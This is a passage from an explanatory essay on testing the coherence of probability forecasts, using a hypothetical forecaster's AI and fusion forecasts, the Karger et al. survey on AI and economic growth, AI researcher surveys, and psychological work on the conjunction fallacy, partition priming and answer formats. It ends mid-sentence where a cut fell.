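She also has to explain why the competition would leave no market at all. One trader commenting on Manifold's *Will fusion provide >2% of US electrical power before 2050?* would be "shocked" if fusion reached even 20 cents per kilowatt-hour by 2050, the price the trader thinks it needs to compete with gas plants that run only at peak times. Böhnlein and colleagues estimated about the same figure for a first magnetic fusion plant, before any savings from experience. A few plants selling to customers willing to pay extra would still be commercial fusion, however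 much solar power there was.

### Governments pause or restrict AI

People often misapply this reason. A pause that prevents superintelligent AI from arriving by 2050 lowers P(A), and Ruth has already allowed for it in her 30% chance of no arrival. It can't also explain a low chance of fusion in futures where the AI does arrive. To lower that chance, governments would have to let someone build the AI and then keep it away from fusion research, or from the robots and factories that would build the fusion plants.

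Even then the effect is limited. Suppose such restrictions have a 50% chance of being imposed, and fusion under them has the same 10% chance as it would without the AI. P(F|A) then falls from 31% to about 21%, and Ruth's overall forecast from 25% to 17.5%. If restrictions were certain, her overall forecast would still be 10%, because losing AI's help wouldn't close the fusion companies that are already building.

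Ruth would also need to predict that the restrictions hold in every country able to build a reactor, including those that import most of their energy. Unless the rules single out fusion, she should lower her forecasts for drugs, robots and economic growth too. Metaculus forecasters don't seem to expect tight restrictions. In October 2026 their median forecast for US employment five years after AGI was about 40% of the population, compared with roughly 60% in recent years, which suggests they expect employers to use AI very widely.

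### A catastrophe stops development

A war, an engineered pandemic or a hostile AI could end fusion research, which would reduce the chance of fusion power to zero, below what it would be without AI. Some people think superintelligent AI is likely to kill everyone, so they have reason to pair a high AI forecast with low forecasts for almost everything else.

But the catastrophe would have to be very likely to explain the low fusion forecast by itself. With Ruth's dated forecasts, it would have to strike first in 91% of the futures with superintelligent AI to bring her total for fusion down to 5%. That amounts to about a 64% chance of such a catastrophe by 2050.

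Few forecasters are that pessimistic. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert in the 2022 tournament put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and of human extinction at 6%. Superforecasters put these chances at 9% and 1%. These figures cover all causes and fifty more years. A 20% chance that catastrophe prevents fusion would lower Ruth's total only from 25% to about 21%.

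If Ruth really expects disaster, her other forecasts should reflect it. She can't consistently give a 64% chance that civilisation will collapse by 2050 and a 90% chance that the world economy will be larger in 2050 than it is now.

### The question asks for a large market share

A forecaster may give fusion a low chance only because the question is whether it will supply a tenth of the world's energy, rather than whether it will become a working business.

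Metaculus forecasters' dates for fusion differ by decades depending on the milestone. The dates come from copies, made between September and November 2025, of three Metaculus pages: *When will a fusion reactor reach ignition* (which also lists similar questions), *When will a private fusion company first report a yearly profit?* (2020) and *When will nuclear fusion provide >10% of the world's primary energy?* (2022). Primary energy means energy in all its original forms, including oil and coal.

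| Milestone | Median date | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Fusion energy reaches five times the heat put into the fuel | July 2037 | 32 |
| Fusion energy matches the energy drawn to run the machine | October 2043 | 32 |
| A private fusion company reports a yearly profit | July 2047 | 76 |
| Fusion supplies 0.1% of primary energy | July 2051 | 95 |
| Fusion supplies over 10% of primary energy | 2075 | 153 |

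The yearly profit milestone is the closest to commercial fusion, though a company could reach it by selling magnets. The median forecast date for this milestone implies a chance of just over 50% by 2050, ten times Ruth's forecast.

A forecaster who relies on market share needs to explain what would keep fusion's share small. The studies that Spitzer and colleagues reviewed project that fusion will supply anywhere from 0.1% to 80% of the world's electricity by 2100. In the study behind the 80% figure, limiting construction to 100 gigawatts a year cut fusion's share to about 20%. Cost matters at least as much. Green Building Africa describes MIT modelling in which fusion could reach 50% of electricity by 2100 if plants cost only $2,800 per kilowatt. Spitzer and colleagues found that expensive fusion plants would make up under 1% of Europe's capacity.

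Superintelligent AI might loosen both limits. Building is slow today. World Nuclear Association's *World Nuclear Outlook Report 2026* (2026) counts eleven fission reactors that started construction in 2025. If Ruth expects fusion builders to go no faster by 2050, she should also doubt that robots will transform other kinds of construction.

### The Metaculus and Manifold questions

Metaculus has asked for a forecast close to Ruth's missing conditional one. *By five years after AGI, will nuclear fusion provide >10% of the world’s energy?* (Metaculus, 2024) had a forecast of 12% in an early 2025 copy, with 35 forecasters and a range of 5% to 25%. By November 2025 the forecast had risen to 20%, with 66 forecasters. The newer figure appears alongside will_aldred's *Five years after AGI, will a Dyson swarm be under construction?* (2024), a question about surrounding the sun with solar collectors.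 Both questions belong to Metaculus' series *Five Years After AGI* (2024), which assumes AGI doesn't cause human extinction, so the forecasts don't account for that outcome.

Forecasters could expect AI to help fusion a great deal and still give only a 12% chance, because the question requires fusion to supply a tenth of the world's energy within five years. At today's usage, that is about 18,000 terawatt-hours a year. Even 12% is a bold forecast compared with the MIT modelling, which, as the World Economic Forum reports it, projects 2 terawatt-hours of fusion energy in 2035, 375 in 2050 and nearly 25,000 in 2100.

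The 56% price on Manifold's *Will we get AGI before we get fusion reactors?*, set by 76 traders, reflects only the order of the two events. "AGI first" would win whether a reactor started a month after AGI or a century after it. The price is therefore compatible with almost any view of how much AI helps fusion.

In October 2025, 19 traders on another Manifold market gave an 8% chance that AGI, net positive fusion and practical quantum computers would all exist by the end of 2029. A month later, Manifold's *Will we get fusion reactors before 2030?* stood at 17%. If both markets used the same definition of fusion, these prices would imply at least a 47% chance of both AGI and quantum computers if fusion arrived by then, which suggests a very strong link. But "net positive" may be easier to achieve than a 24-hour run at engineering breakeven. Under the 2039 version of the question, a trader,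 Bolton Bailey, wondered whether the price implied a correlation, and another replied that AGI should greatly speed up the other two.

Samples this small can show that some interested people consider a number reasonable, and perhaps whether a crowd leans towards 10% or 90%, but they can't distinguish 12% from 20%. The jump between those figures may reflect new forecasters as much as new evidence. The participants chose to take part, so we can't infer from their answers what fusion engineers think. Manifold reports that its forecasts are on average within 4 percentage points of the true probability, but it can measure this only on settled questions, and its AGI-or-fusion market could stay open until 2100.

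### A test in four steps

The test for a pair of forecasts such as Ruth's is short:

1. Write down exactly what each event requires and by when. If the definitions or deadlines differ, ask for new forecasts that match.
2. Divide the forecast for fusion by the forecast for AI to get the upper limit on fusion given AI. If the AI's arrival date matters, ask for a forecast for each period.
3. Ask the forecaster whether she accepts that limit, and why fusion would be so unlikely even with the AI.
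4. Work out what else would be true if her reasons were right, and compare it with her other forecasts.

Metaculus's forecasts can serve as a test case if we treat them as one person's. The crowd gives general AI about a 75% chance of arriving by October 2036, and fusion about a 50% chance of supplying over 10% of primary energy by 2075. If AI does arrive by 2036, the chance of that much fusion by 2075 is therefore at most 50/75, or 67%. So the crowd must accept at least a one in three chance that fusion still falls short almost forty years later. Competition from solar power is a good reason for that. Such a shortfall also fits Manifold's *What share of global energy will come from nuclear power?*, where traders in April 2026 expected fission and fusion together to supply 22% in 2075.

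The 20% chance that fusion supplies over 10% of the world's energy within five years of AGI is harder to defend. If that chance applied even to AGI that arrived by October 2036, the crowd would have to give fusion at least a 15% chance of supplying a tenth of the world's energy by October 2041. A tenth would be almost fifty times as much fusion energy as the MIT modelling projects for 2050, and it would come nine years sooner. A forecaster who thought 15% was too high would have to lower the 20%, at least for cases where AGI arrives early, or push back the date for AGI.

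## What coherence checks found in real expert surveys

A large survey about AI and the American economy collected forecasts similar to Ruth's invented ones from real people. The organisers asked each person how likely fast AI progress is, what would follow from it, and what they expect overall. They then looked for contradictions in each person's answers and gave the experts a chance to fix them.

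### The study of AI and economic growth

For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and think tanks, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took eight hours on average. Experts earned $100 an hour, but only about 3% of the 4,866 contacted completed it. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, so the team adjusted the economists' results for experience and location.

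Everyone considered three scenarios for what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030:

- **Slow.** AI is a capable assistant. It can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- **Moderate.** AI can handle almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere that people can.
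- **Rapid.** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It shrinks years of research to months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

The scenarios describe what AI can do as cheaply and reliably as a person, not how widely businesses use it. The AI in the rapid scenario is less capable than Ruth's superintelligent AI, but close enough to show how experts think about the effects of very capable AI.

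For each scenario, participants estimated the probability that a panel of experts at the end of 2030 would choose it most often as the best match for the world. They then forecast economic measures for 2030 and 2050, first without assuming any scenario and then assuming each one in turn. One measure was the annual growth of GDP, the economy's total output, averaged over five years. Another was labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one.

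These answers overlap, because the law of total probability also works for averages:

expected growth = P(slow) × growth if slow + P(moderate) × growth if moderate + P(rapid) × growth if rapid

A participant's scenario answers therefore imply an overall forecast, just as Ruth's conditional forecasts implied a 29.5% chance of fusion.

### Seven checks for odd answers

The team ran seven checks on each person's median forecasts. A median forecast of 2.5% growth means the person thinks growth is equally likely to be above or below 2.5%.

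| Check | What it flags | Is a flagged answer always a contradiction? |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | The unconditional forecast differs from the one the scenario answers imply by more than five times its own size | Usually |
| Range | The unconditional forecast is higher or lower than all three scenario forecasts | Yes |
| Order | The forecasts neither rise nor fall steadily from slow to moderate to rapid | No: moderate AI might raise growth and rapid AI might start a war |
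| Direction | Faster AI has the opposite effect to the one that over 85% of participants expect | No: the majority may be wrong |
| Timeline | Faster AI has opposite effects in 2030 and 2050 | No: AI might disrupt the economy before it enriches it |
| Magnitude | A forecast is extreme, such as growth below −2% or above 30% | No: the future may be extreme |
| Jobs total | Unemployment and the shares of white-collar, blue-collar and service jobs sum to more than 100% | Usually |

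The weighted-average check catches almost nobody. Someone who forecasts 2.5% growth passes unless her scenario answers imply growth above 15% or below −10%. The check is useless for labour force participation, because a person who forecasts 61% would fail only if her other answers implied more than 366% or a negative number. Ruth, who gave fusion a 5% chance while her other forecasts implied 29.5%, would also pass, because the check allows a gap of 25 points and hers is 24.5.

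Karger and colleagues excluded only answers that failed the range check, a failure they describe as a clear logical inconsistency. The rule behind the check holds for medians as well as averages. If growth has at least an even chance of staying below 4% in every scenario, it has at least an even chance of staying below 4% overall. If the three scenarios cover every possible future, a forecast that breaks this rule is inconsistent whatever the forecaster believes about AI.

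Ruth would also pass the range check, because her 5% is at the bottom of the 5% to 40% range. A person can therefore contradict herself badly without meeting the study's only grounds for exclusion.

The jobs total is a less strict check than the range check, because the sectors' shares must add up to 100% but their medians don't have to. Suppose there are three sectors and three equally likely futures, and in each future a different pair of sectors splits the workforce evenly. Each sector then has half the workforce in two of the three futures, so its median share is 50%, and the three medians sum to 150% without any contradiction.

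The remaining checks mainly catch typing mistakes and misunderstood questions. The team acknowledged that these checks would flag many reasonable forecasts, so it made sense to ask people about their flagged answers and keep them.

### How many people failed

The team emailed the experts and superforecasters whose answers it had flagged, explained the problem and invited them to revise. It said they could keep answers that reflected their real views. It did not contact members of the public, although their forecasts had several of the same faults. Then it removed the forecasts that still failed the range check.

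| Group | Before | After, for GDP growth | After, for labour force participation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 69 | 64 | 60 |
| AI experts | 52 | 47 | 47 |
| Superforecasters | 38 | 35 | 34 |
| Public | 401 | 261 | 226 |

Coherence checks removed 35% of the public's growth forecasts but only 7% of the economists'. This comparison is biased in the economists' favor because only they had a chance to correct their mistakes, so their 7% leaves out everyone who contradicted themselves at first and then revised.

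The numbers are also lower because the table includes only people with usable forecasts for both years, so a mistake about 2050 also removed a person's forecast for 2030. When each year is counted separately, 295 members of the public passed for growth in 2030 and 286 for 2050, which means more than a quarter still failed in each year. The first column already excludes 21 economists and 5 AI professionals, whom the team dropped only because they didn't meet the criteria for their group.

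Correcting and removing forecasts barely changed the results. The economists' unconditional growth forecast stayed at 2.5% for both years, and their 2030 forecast for the rapid scenario fell from 3.5% to 3.3%. The largest changes to the growth forecasts were half a percentage point, in the 2050 rapid-scenario forecasts of the superforecasters (from 4.5% to 4.0%) and the public (from 5.0% to 4.5%). No median forecast of labour force participation changed by more than about one percentage point.

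The contradictions therefore don't seem to have pushed the group forecasts strongly in one direction. But a median is hard to move, because it ignores how extreme the highest and lowest answers are. A stable median is reassuring for anyone using the survey's overall results, but it doesn't show that the individual forecasts were sound or that the people who passed the checks were more accurate.

Some contradictions appear only when forecasters also say how uncertain they are. If a forecaster gives the rapid scenario a 30% chance, and growth above 6% a 50% chance in that scenario, she must give growth above 6% at least a 15% chance overall. She can't then also be 90% sure that growth will stay below 4%, though her median forecast could still pass the range check.

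Karger and colleagues found conflicts of this kind when they fitted curves to people's stated ranges. The main text gives a failure rate of 11–21% for economists, depending on the question, but the detailed figures run from about 6% to 16%. For the public, the rate reached 42% on one question. Some failures may come from the shape of the fitted curves rather than people's beliefs, but contradictions were probably more common than the exclusions suggest.

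### Large AI progress and ordinary growth

On average, economists gave a 61% chance that AI progress by 2030 would be moderate or rapid. Yet their median forecast for growth was 2.5% in both 2030 and 2050, barely above the 2.4% of the previous five years. This is the study's main result, and Karger and colleagues call it "an apparent tension".

The scenario forecasts show whether it is more than apparent. Economists gave average probabilities of 38.6%, 47.4% and 14.0% to slow, moderate and rapid progress. Their median growth forecasts for 2050 in those scenarios were 2.0%, 2.8% and 3.5%. Together these imply:

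0.386 × 2.0% + 0.474 × 2.8% + 0.140 × 3.5% ≈ 2.6%

The economists' stated forecast of 2.5% is almost the same. They expect AI to improve a great deal but economic growth to stay ordinary, because they think growth would be fairly ordinary even if AI improved very quickly.

The same calculation for the other groups gives a less tidy picture.

| Group | Growth in 2050 if slow | If moderate | If rapid | Implied overall | Stated overall |
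|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 2.6% | 2.5% |
| AI experts | 2.6% | 4.0% | 5.3% | 3.7% | 3.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.2% | 2.6% | 4.0% | 2.6% | 2.5% |
| Public | 2.2% | 3.0% | 4.5% | 2.9% | 3.0% |

The AI experts' answers are 0.7 points apart, which may or may not be a real inconsistency, because the formula is exact for averages but the survey asked for medians. Suppose someone gives an 80% chance to a scenario with 2% growth and a 20% chance to one with 10% growth. Her average forecast is 3.6%, but her median is 2%, because growth is 2% in most of the futures she imagines. The median answers to different questions may also come from different people. This matters most for the AI experts, who disagreed widely, with the middle half of their forecasts for the rapid scenario running from 3.1% to 10%. We would need their individual answers to tell whether they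 contradicted themselves.

The economists' forecasts are nearly coherent, so anyone who finds them odd has to dispute the growth forecasts for the individual scenarios. Giving rapid progress a higher probability would change the implied overall growth forecast very little. If economists raised that probability from 14% to 50% and reduced the probabilities of the other two scenarios in proportion, the implied forecast would rise from 2.6% to 3.0%. If they were certain of rapid progress, it would be 3.5%. For it to reach 5% with the probabilities unchanged, they would have to expect growth of about 21% a year in the rapid scenario.

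This matters because AI has advanced quickly since the survey closed, and economists might now think rapid progress more likely. Experts in the February 2026 LEAP survey already leaned more towards the rapid scenario, but Karger and colleagues found little difference in their economic forecasts.

### Whether the economists' scenario forecasts are reasonable

The economists' forecast of 2.5% growth is roughly one percentage point above official long-term forecasts for the late 2040s, which are 1.3% and 1.6%. In the rapid scenario they expect about one point more than their own 2.5%, which would make the American economy 25% larger in 2050 than in their unconditional forecast. They are uncertain about growth in that scenario, with a wide median range of 1% to 7% for 2050 and a 10% chance of a figure above the range.

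A summary of *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) groups the economists' reasons for expecting modest growth. Some pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. Others expected an ageing population, trade wars or political instability to offset part of the gain. Some thought shortages of power, chips and data centres would limit it, and a few worried that rapid AI progress would lead to unrest or war.

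Slow adoption is a good reason to expect little effect from the rapid scenario's AI by 2030, when it would be new, but a weaker one by 2050, when businesses would have had twenty years to adopt it. If slow adoption were the main obstacle, the economists' forecasts for that scenario should rise a lot between the two dates, but they rise only from 3.3% to 3.5%. The AI experts' forecasts rise from 3.7% to 5.3%, which fits slow adoption better.

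The economists could reply that AI might cause a burst of growth in the 2030s that is over by the late 2040s, when the survey measures growth again. That answer is coherent, but anyone who gives it should also forecast high growth in the years between. They could instead expect the lasting bottlenecks to matter more than the delay. That is coherent too, but they should then say which bottleneck would last through two decades of cheap, capable robots.

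Other growth researchers give very different conditional forecasts. Karger and colleagues cite Erdil and Besiroglu, who gave roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if AI can broadly substitute for human labour. Explosive growth is far above recent rates, and some writers have discussed rates of around 30% a year. Every group's median in the survey was far below that, even for the rapid scenario.

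### What the economists disagree about

The economist Tom Cunningham had argued that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. Karger and colleagues tested this by measuring where the spread in the forecasts comes from. They used variance, the average squared distance from the mean, which divides neatly into parts:

total variance = average variance within scenarios + variance between the scenarios' averages

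They combined the slow and moderate scenarios for this purpose, then divided each part again. Some of the spread comes from each economist's own uncertainty, and some comes from differences between economists. The shares for growth in 2030 were:

| Source of the spread | Each economist's own uncertainty | Disagreement between economists |
|---|---|---|
| What growth would be in a given scenario | 78.7% | 16.1% |
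| Which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 0.3% |

Most of the spread comes from the uncertainty that individual economists express in their own forecasts. Nearly all of the disagreement between economists is about what growth would be in a given scenario. The contrast is even larger for labour force participation in 2050, where disagreement within scenarios accounts for 39.7% of the variance and disagreement about which scenario will happen accounts for 0.2%.

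The method doesn't always produce this result. Karger and colleagues illustrate the method with two invented forecasters. One gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects 8% growth if it happens, and the other gives it a 10% chance and expects 6%. Without rapid progress, both expect growth of just over 2%. Disagreement about how likely each scenario is accounts for 11% of the variance, and disagreement about growth within each scenario accounts for about 3%.

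In that example, rapid AI would quadruple growth, so someone who gives it a 40% chance would forecast much higher growth than someone who gives it 10%. In the real survey, rapid AI would raise growth only from 2.5% to 3.3%, so the same disagreement hardly changes the forecast, which helps to explain the result. Cunningham could therefore still be right about a wider group that includes people who expect explosive growth.

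Karger and colleagues also note that each scenario combines many abilities, so two economists who both accept the rapid scenario may picture quite different machines. Some of their apparent disagreement about economics could therefore be disagreement about AI. The written explanations suggest this effect was small, because people who departed from the scenarios mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics.

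Ruth and her critics should ask for conditional forecasts early, because two people can argue for hours about whether superintelligent AI will arrive by 2050 when they actually disagree about how it would affect fusion power.

### Every task by 2047, every occupation by 2116

A survey of 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 found a gap that is harder to explain. Their combined forecasts gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to outperform humans at every task by 2047, but did not reach a 50% chance that every occupation would be fully automatable until 2116.

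An occupation is largely a collection of tasks, so if machines can do every task better than people, it is hard to see which occupation they couldn't take over. By the rule for events that contain one another, full automation of occupations should then be at least as likely by 2047 as machines that beat humans at every task. Yet in the forecasts, the even-odds date for occupations was 69 years later than the one for tasks. The dates for a 10% chance were only ten years apart, 2027 for tasks and 2037 for occupations.

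*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* explains the gap by saying that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. But the survey question asked when occupations will become *automatable*, which depends on what machines can do and not on whether employers use them. The surveyed researchers may have read it as asking when machines will actually replace every worker, in which case their beliefs were more coherent than their answers.

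These dates are now mainly of historical interest, because AI has progressed so much since 2023. They were already changing quickly then. In the previous year's survey they were 2060 for tasks and 2164 for occupations, so the gap shrank from 104 years to 69.

It is unclear whether newer surveys repeat the gap. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 question defined AGI in terms of both occupations and the tasks within them, and the median expert still gave it an 80% chance this century. This suggests that mentioning occupations doesn't always push forecasts into the next century, though the question left out physical work. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported on a new survey of AI researchers, but the headline result was about policy, with more than half favouring slowing or stopping the development of the most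 advanced AI.

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters put the chance of "advanced AI" by 2060 at 50%. The forecast in the follow-up survey was 13% for AGI by 2070. The two are compatible because the follow-up survey used a more demanding definition, but together they imply a strong claim. Advanced AI must have at least a 50% chance by 2070, so if it arrives by then, the chance that the more demanding AGI does too is at most 13/50, or 26%.

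Such a person must therefore think that AI could reach the advanced level and still probably fail to replace human labour cheaply or transform society to a similar degree by 2070. That view is defensible if they expect robots or adoption to lag far behind, but it is a substantial claim that neither question covered directly.

### Percentages that are not probabilities of an event

Some apparent inconsistencies come from misreading surveys. In a survey by the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, 58% of respondents expected AGI. That figure is a share of respondents, not an estimate of the probability of AGI.

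If 58% of experts expect AGI, the average probability across all the experts could be anywhere from 29% to 79%, assuming that those who expect AGI give it at least a 50% chance and the rest give it at most 50%. The average would be 29% if those who expect AGI all gave it 50% and the rest gave it zero, and 79% if those who expect it were certain and the rest gave it 50%. Dividing a 5% forecast for fusion by 58% gives a ceiling of 8.6% for the probability of fusion given AGI, but that ceiling might not apply to any individual participant.

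The 23% figure from the LEAP survey caused a similar problem. It is a forecast of how the panel will vote, but the Forecasting Research Institute, which organised the survey, first reported these answers as ordinary probabilities, including the claim that experts "give a 28% chance" to slow progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (November 2025) criticised this.

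The institute then corrected its report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario, as *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* records. An expert who was certain that 23% would choose the rapid scenario and half would choose the moderate one would give the rapid scenario no chance of being the most popular choice.

In the study by Karger and colleagues, the economists' 14% is the chance that rapid AI progress will be the most popular choice. A reader who compared it with the 23% might wrongly conclude that two groups of experts disagreed by nine points about rapid progress.

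Wording can still cause problems when the labels are correct. The same critique describes a survey on existential risk that the institute published in 2023. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when respondents answered with a percentage. It was about 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower, when respondents answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples of other events' probabilities. Both versions covered the same event by the same date, so different definitions can't explain the gap.

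## What an inconsistency shows about how forecasts were made

The two extinction estimates differed by a factor of 750,000, although nothing about the danger had changed. Contradictions like this one and Ruth's are evidence about how people turn beliefs into numbers. Ruth gave commercial fusion a 5% chance by 2050, but her other three answers implied 29.5%. Several different causes could produce that gap. Most of them would also affect her answers to other questions, so asking her a few more can often tell the causes apart.

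### Questions answered in isolation

When Ruth gave her 5%, she may have pictured 2050 as today's world with newer reactors, leaving out AI because nobody had mentioned it. Her forecast for fusion without superintelligent AI is also 5%, as we would expect if she had answered that narrower question both times.

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, describe an experiment on professionals that bears on this. In July 1982 they questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them working analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two powers would suspend relations. The second event is narrower, so it can't be more likely. But the average answer was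 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. (These are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high answers.)

Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman argued that people judge a scenario partly by how well its parts fit together, so adding an invasion can make the scenario seem more likely by giving the suspension a cause. Another possible explanation, closer to isolation, is that the first group never thought of Poland. If so, their 0.14% was too low because it left out one of the more likely causes of a break in relations.

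A second question from the same study somewhat supports this reading. Adding "a dramatic increase in oil prices" to a 30% drop in American oil consumption raised the average probability estimate only from 0.22% to 0.36%. Tversky and Kahneman suspect that the effect was smaller because anyone who imagines Americans using far less oil already thinks of high prices.

We could tell which explanation is right by asking the second group in Istanbul for the chance of a suspension for any reason. An answer of 0.6% would mean they had thought of a route to suspension that the first group overlooked, while 0.14% would mean they had contradicted themselves.

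Isolation also makes the order of questions matter. Suppose half of a panel forecasts fusion first and the other half forecasts AI first. If the second half gives fusion a much higher chance, the AI question must have reminded them of something the others left out. Such reminders can have large effects. Tversky and Kahneman asked 147 students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 *and* had had one. Of these students, 65% gave a higher percentage for the second group, even though everyone in it also belongs to the first. When another 159 students also had to estimate the percentage of men over 55 before estimating the combination, only 31% made the mistake.

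### Different histories as guides

Ruth could remember AI while thinking about fusion and still arrive at 5%. Forecasters usually start from a reference class, a group of past cases they use as a guide to the present one. For AI she might use the rapid progress of the past few years, and for fusion the many target dates engineers have missed.

Her choice matters a great deal, because the two fields' bare records are much the same. Physicists have worked on fusion power for about seventy years, and AI has been a field of research since 1956. Laplace's rule of succession is a simple formula for events that have never happened. After n years without success, it gives this chance of success within the next m years:

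m / (n + m + 1)

After 70 years without success, and with 24 years left until 2050, the rule gives 24/95, or about 25%, for both technologies. Ruth gives 70% and 5%. The rule is crude, since it treats 1956 and 2026 as equally promising years, but it shows that 70 years of failure alone don't justify a forecast as low as 5%. She must be giving extra weight to the broken promises in one field and the recent gains in the other.

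Both choices may be sensible. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares forecasts on 38 short-term questions from its 2022 tournament with what had happened by mid-2025. Experts and superforecasters had both underestimated AI progress and overestimated improvements in climate technology. Someone who corrected for both errors would raise her AI forecasts and lower her clean energy ones, widening the gap between a pair of forecasts like Ruth's.

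Her mistake would be to apply fusion's track record to futures with superintelligent AI. The whole record comes from years without it, so it is good evidence about P(F|not A) but poor evidence about P(F|A).

A forecaster who answered without considering AI will probably revise her 5% when someone mentions it. One who considered AI but relied on the technology's track record will defend the 5% by listing past disappointments. She should also be pessimistic about other technologies with a bad history, even where AI could plainly do most of the remaining work.

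### How a question divides up the possibilities

Tversky and Koehler (1994) proposed in *Support Theory* that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. A fuller description brings more possibilities to mind, so the event seems more likely. In one of their experiments, people put the chance that a death was from natural causes at 58% on average. Others judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their averages of 22%, 18% and 33% add up to 73%.

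The theory also predicts that detail about the alternatives will lower a forecast. Ruth's 5% might rise if the question mentioned "a tokamak, a laser plant or some other design", and fall if it listed the ways a fusion company can fail. But detail doesn't always raise estimates. In 13 experiments published in 2023, Karmarkar and Kupor found that people underestimate a risk when they learn the small probability of each route to it.

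A forecast can also depend on how many possibilities the question suggests. In 2003, Fox and Rottenstreich compared two wordings of the same question. In the first, they asked how likely Sunday was to be hotter than every other day of the coming week. This suggests two possibilities, yes and no, so someone with no relevant information may start at one half. In the second, they asked how likely it was that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday, which suggests seven possibilities and a starting point of one seventh.

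In questions of this kind, 49% of people who got the second wording gave exactly the equal share, compared with 19% of those who got the first. The effect remained when people had relevant information. Among people who had read part of a job applicant's recommendation letter, the median estimate of the applicant's chance was 40% with the yes-or-no wording and 23% with the wording that drew attention to all the candidates.

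These groups were small, with 20 to 53 people for each wording. Ding and Feldman, in *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, repeated most of the experiments with 603 Americans. The wording still changed people's stated probabilities in most cases, but it had no consistent effect on which bets they chose. Espinosa (2025), in *Understanding probability assessments with partitioned framing*, notes that most of the effects were in the same direction as in the original experiments but smaller.

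Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, suggest that a typical person starts with equal chances for every listed option and then adjusts too little. We can write this as a weighted average:

stated forecast = w × equal share + (1 − w) × considered belief

Suppose Ruth's considered belief is that commercial fusion has a 10% chance by 2050, and that w is 0.3. One survey offers her four options: before 2040, the 2040s, the 2050s, and later or never. Two of the four fall before 2050, so their equal share is 50% and she gives them a total of 22%. Another survey offers her a different four: by 2050, 2050 to 2075, 2075 to 2100, and later or never. One of these falls before 2050, so its equal share is 25% and she gives it 14.5%.

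We would detect this cause by changing the list and keeping the event the same. The cause can't explain why Ruth's fusion forecast is so low, because she would start at 50% on a yes-or-no question, and adjusting too little would leave her answer too high. It could explain her 40% for fusion with superintelligent AI, which is close to 50%. The economists' 14% for rapid AI progress may be a little high for the same reason, since they would start at 33% for each of the three scenarios.

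Wording can affect forecasts even when both questions list the same options. It probably explains part of the 69-year gap between the dates AI researchers gave for the automation of tasks and of occupations.

### Percentages, odds and counts

The 750,000-fold difference comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's report on its tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 according to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Besides the experts and superforecasters, the team surveyed 912 college graduates, who first answered in percentages.

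Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, describes a follow-up with the same people in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The team showed them the probabilities of about ten other events, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It then asked them to give their forecasts by filling in the X in "1 in X". The median for extinction by 2100 fell 750,000-fold, and the median for extinction caused by AI fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

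The team had changed both the form of the answer and the examples beside it, so nobody can attribute the whole drop to the switch from percentages to odds. A follow-up survey suggests that the examples caused much of the drop. When the team removed the least likely examples, several people chose the lowest number still on the list. They may have meant only that extinction is about as unlikely as anything they could think of.

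Karger also describes a podcast interview in which Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she had to be an optimist about whether AI would cause human extinction, and then put the chance at about 15%. That number sounds low on a scale from 0 to 100. When Karger spoke in 2024, the institute hadn't yet tried the second format on experts or superforecasters. They may be less sensitive to the format, since they handle probabilities more often and many already had settled views, but no one knew how much less.

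If Ruth's 5% means little more than "very unlikely", the 7% ceiling we calculated from it is falsely precise. The ceiling on fusion given superintelligent AI would be 0.7% if she had answered "1 in 200" and 14% if she had answered "1 in 10". Her 70% is probably more reliable, because people have plenty of practice with numbers in the middle of the scale.

Asking for counts seems to reduce some errors. When Tversky and Kahneman asked how many of 100 men had had heart attacks, instead of what percentage, only 25% of the students made the impossible judgement. The figure was 11% among students who first estimated how many of the men were over 55. Collins's *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky* discusses the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's stronger claim that many such biases disappear when questions ask about frequencies. In this example the error became much rarer but did not disappear. Possible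 futures are also harder to count than men in a health survey. Ruth can answer a question about 1,000 possible versions of 2050, but only one will happen, and she has to imagine the rest.

### Random error

Ruth may also have no systematic bias at all. Fintan Costello and Paul Watts proposed in 2014 that people estimate probabilities in a basically correct way but with noise. In their model, a person calls cases to mind and counts how many fit the event, and has a chance d of miscounting each one. If the true share is p, the person correctly counts a fitting case with probability 1 − d and wrongly counts any other case with probability d. So the average estimate is:

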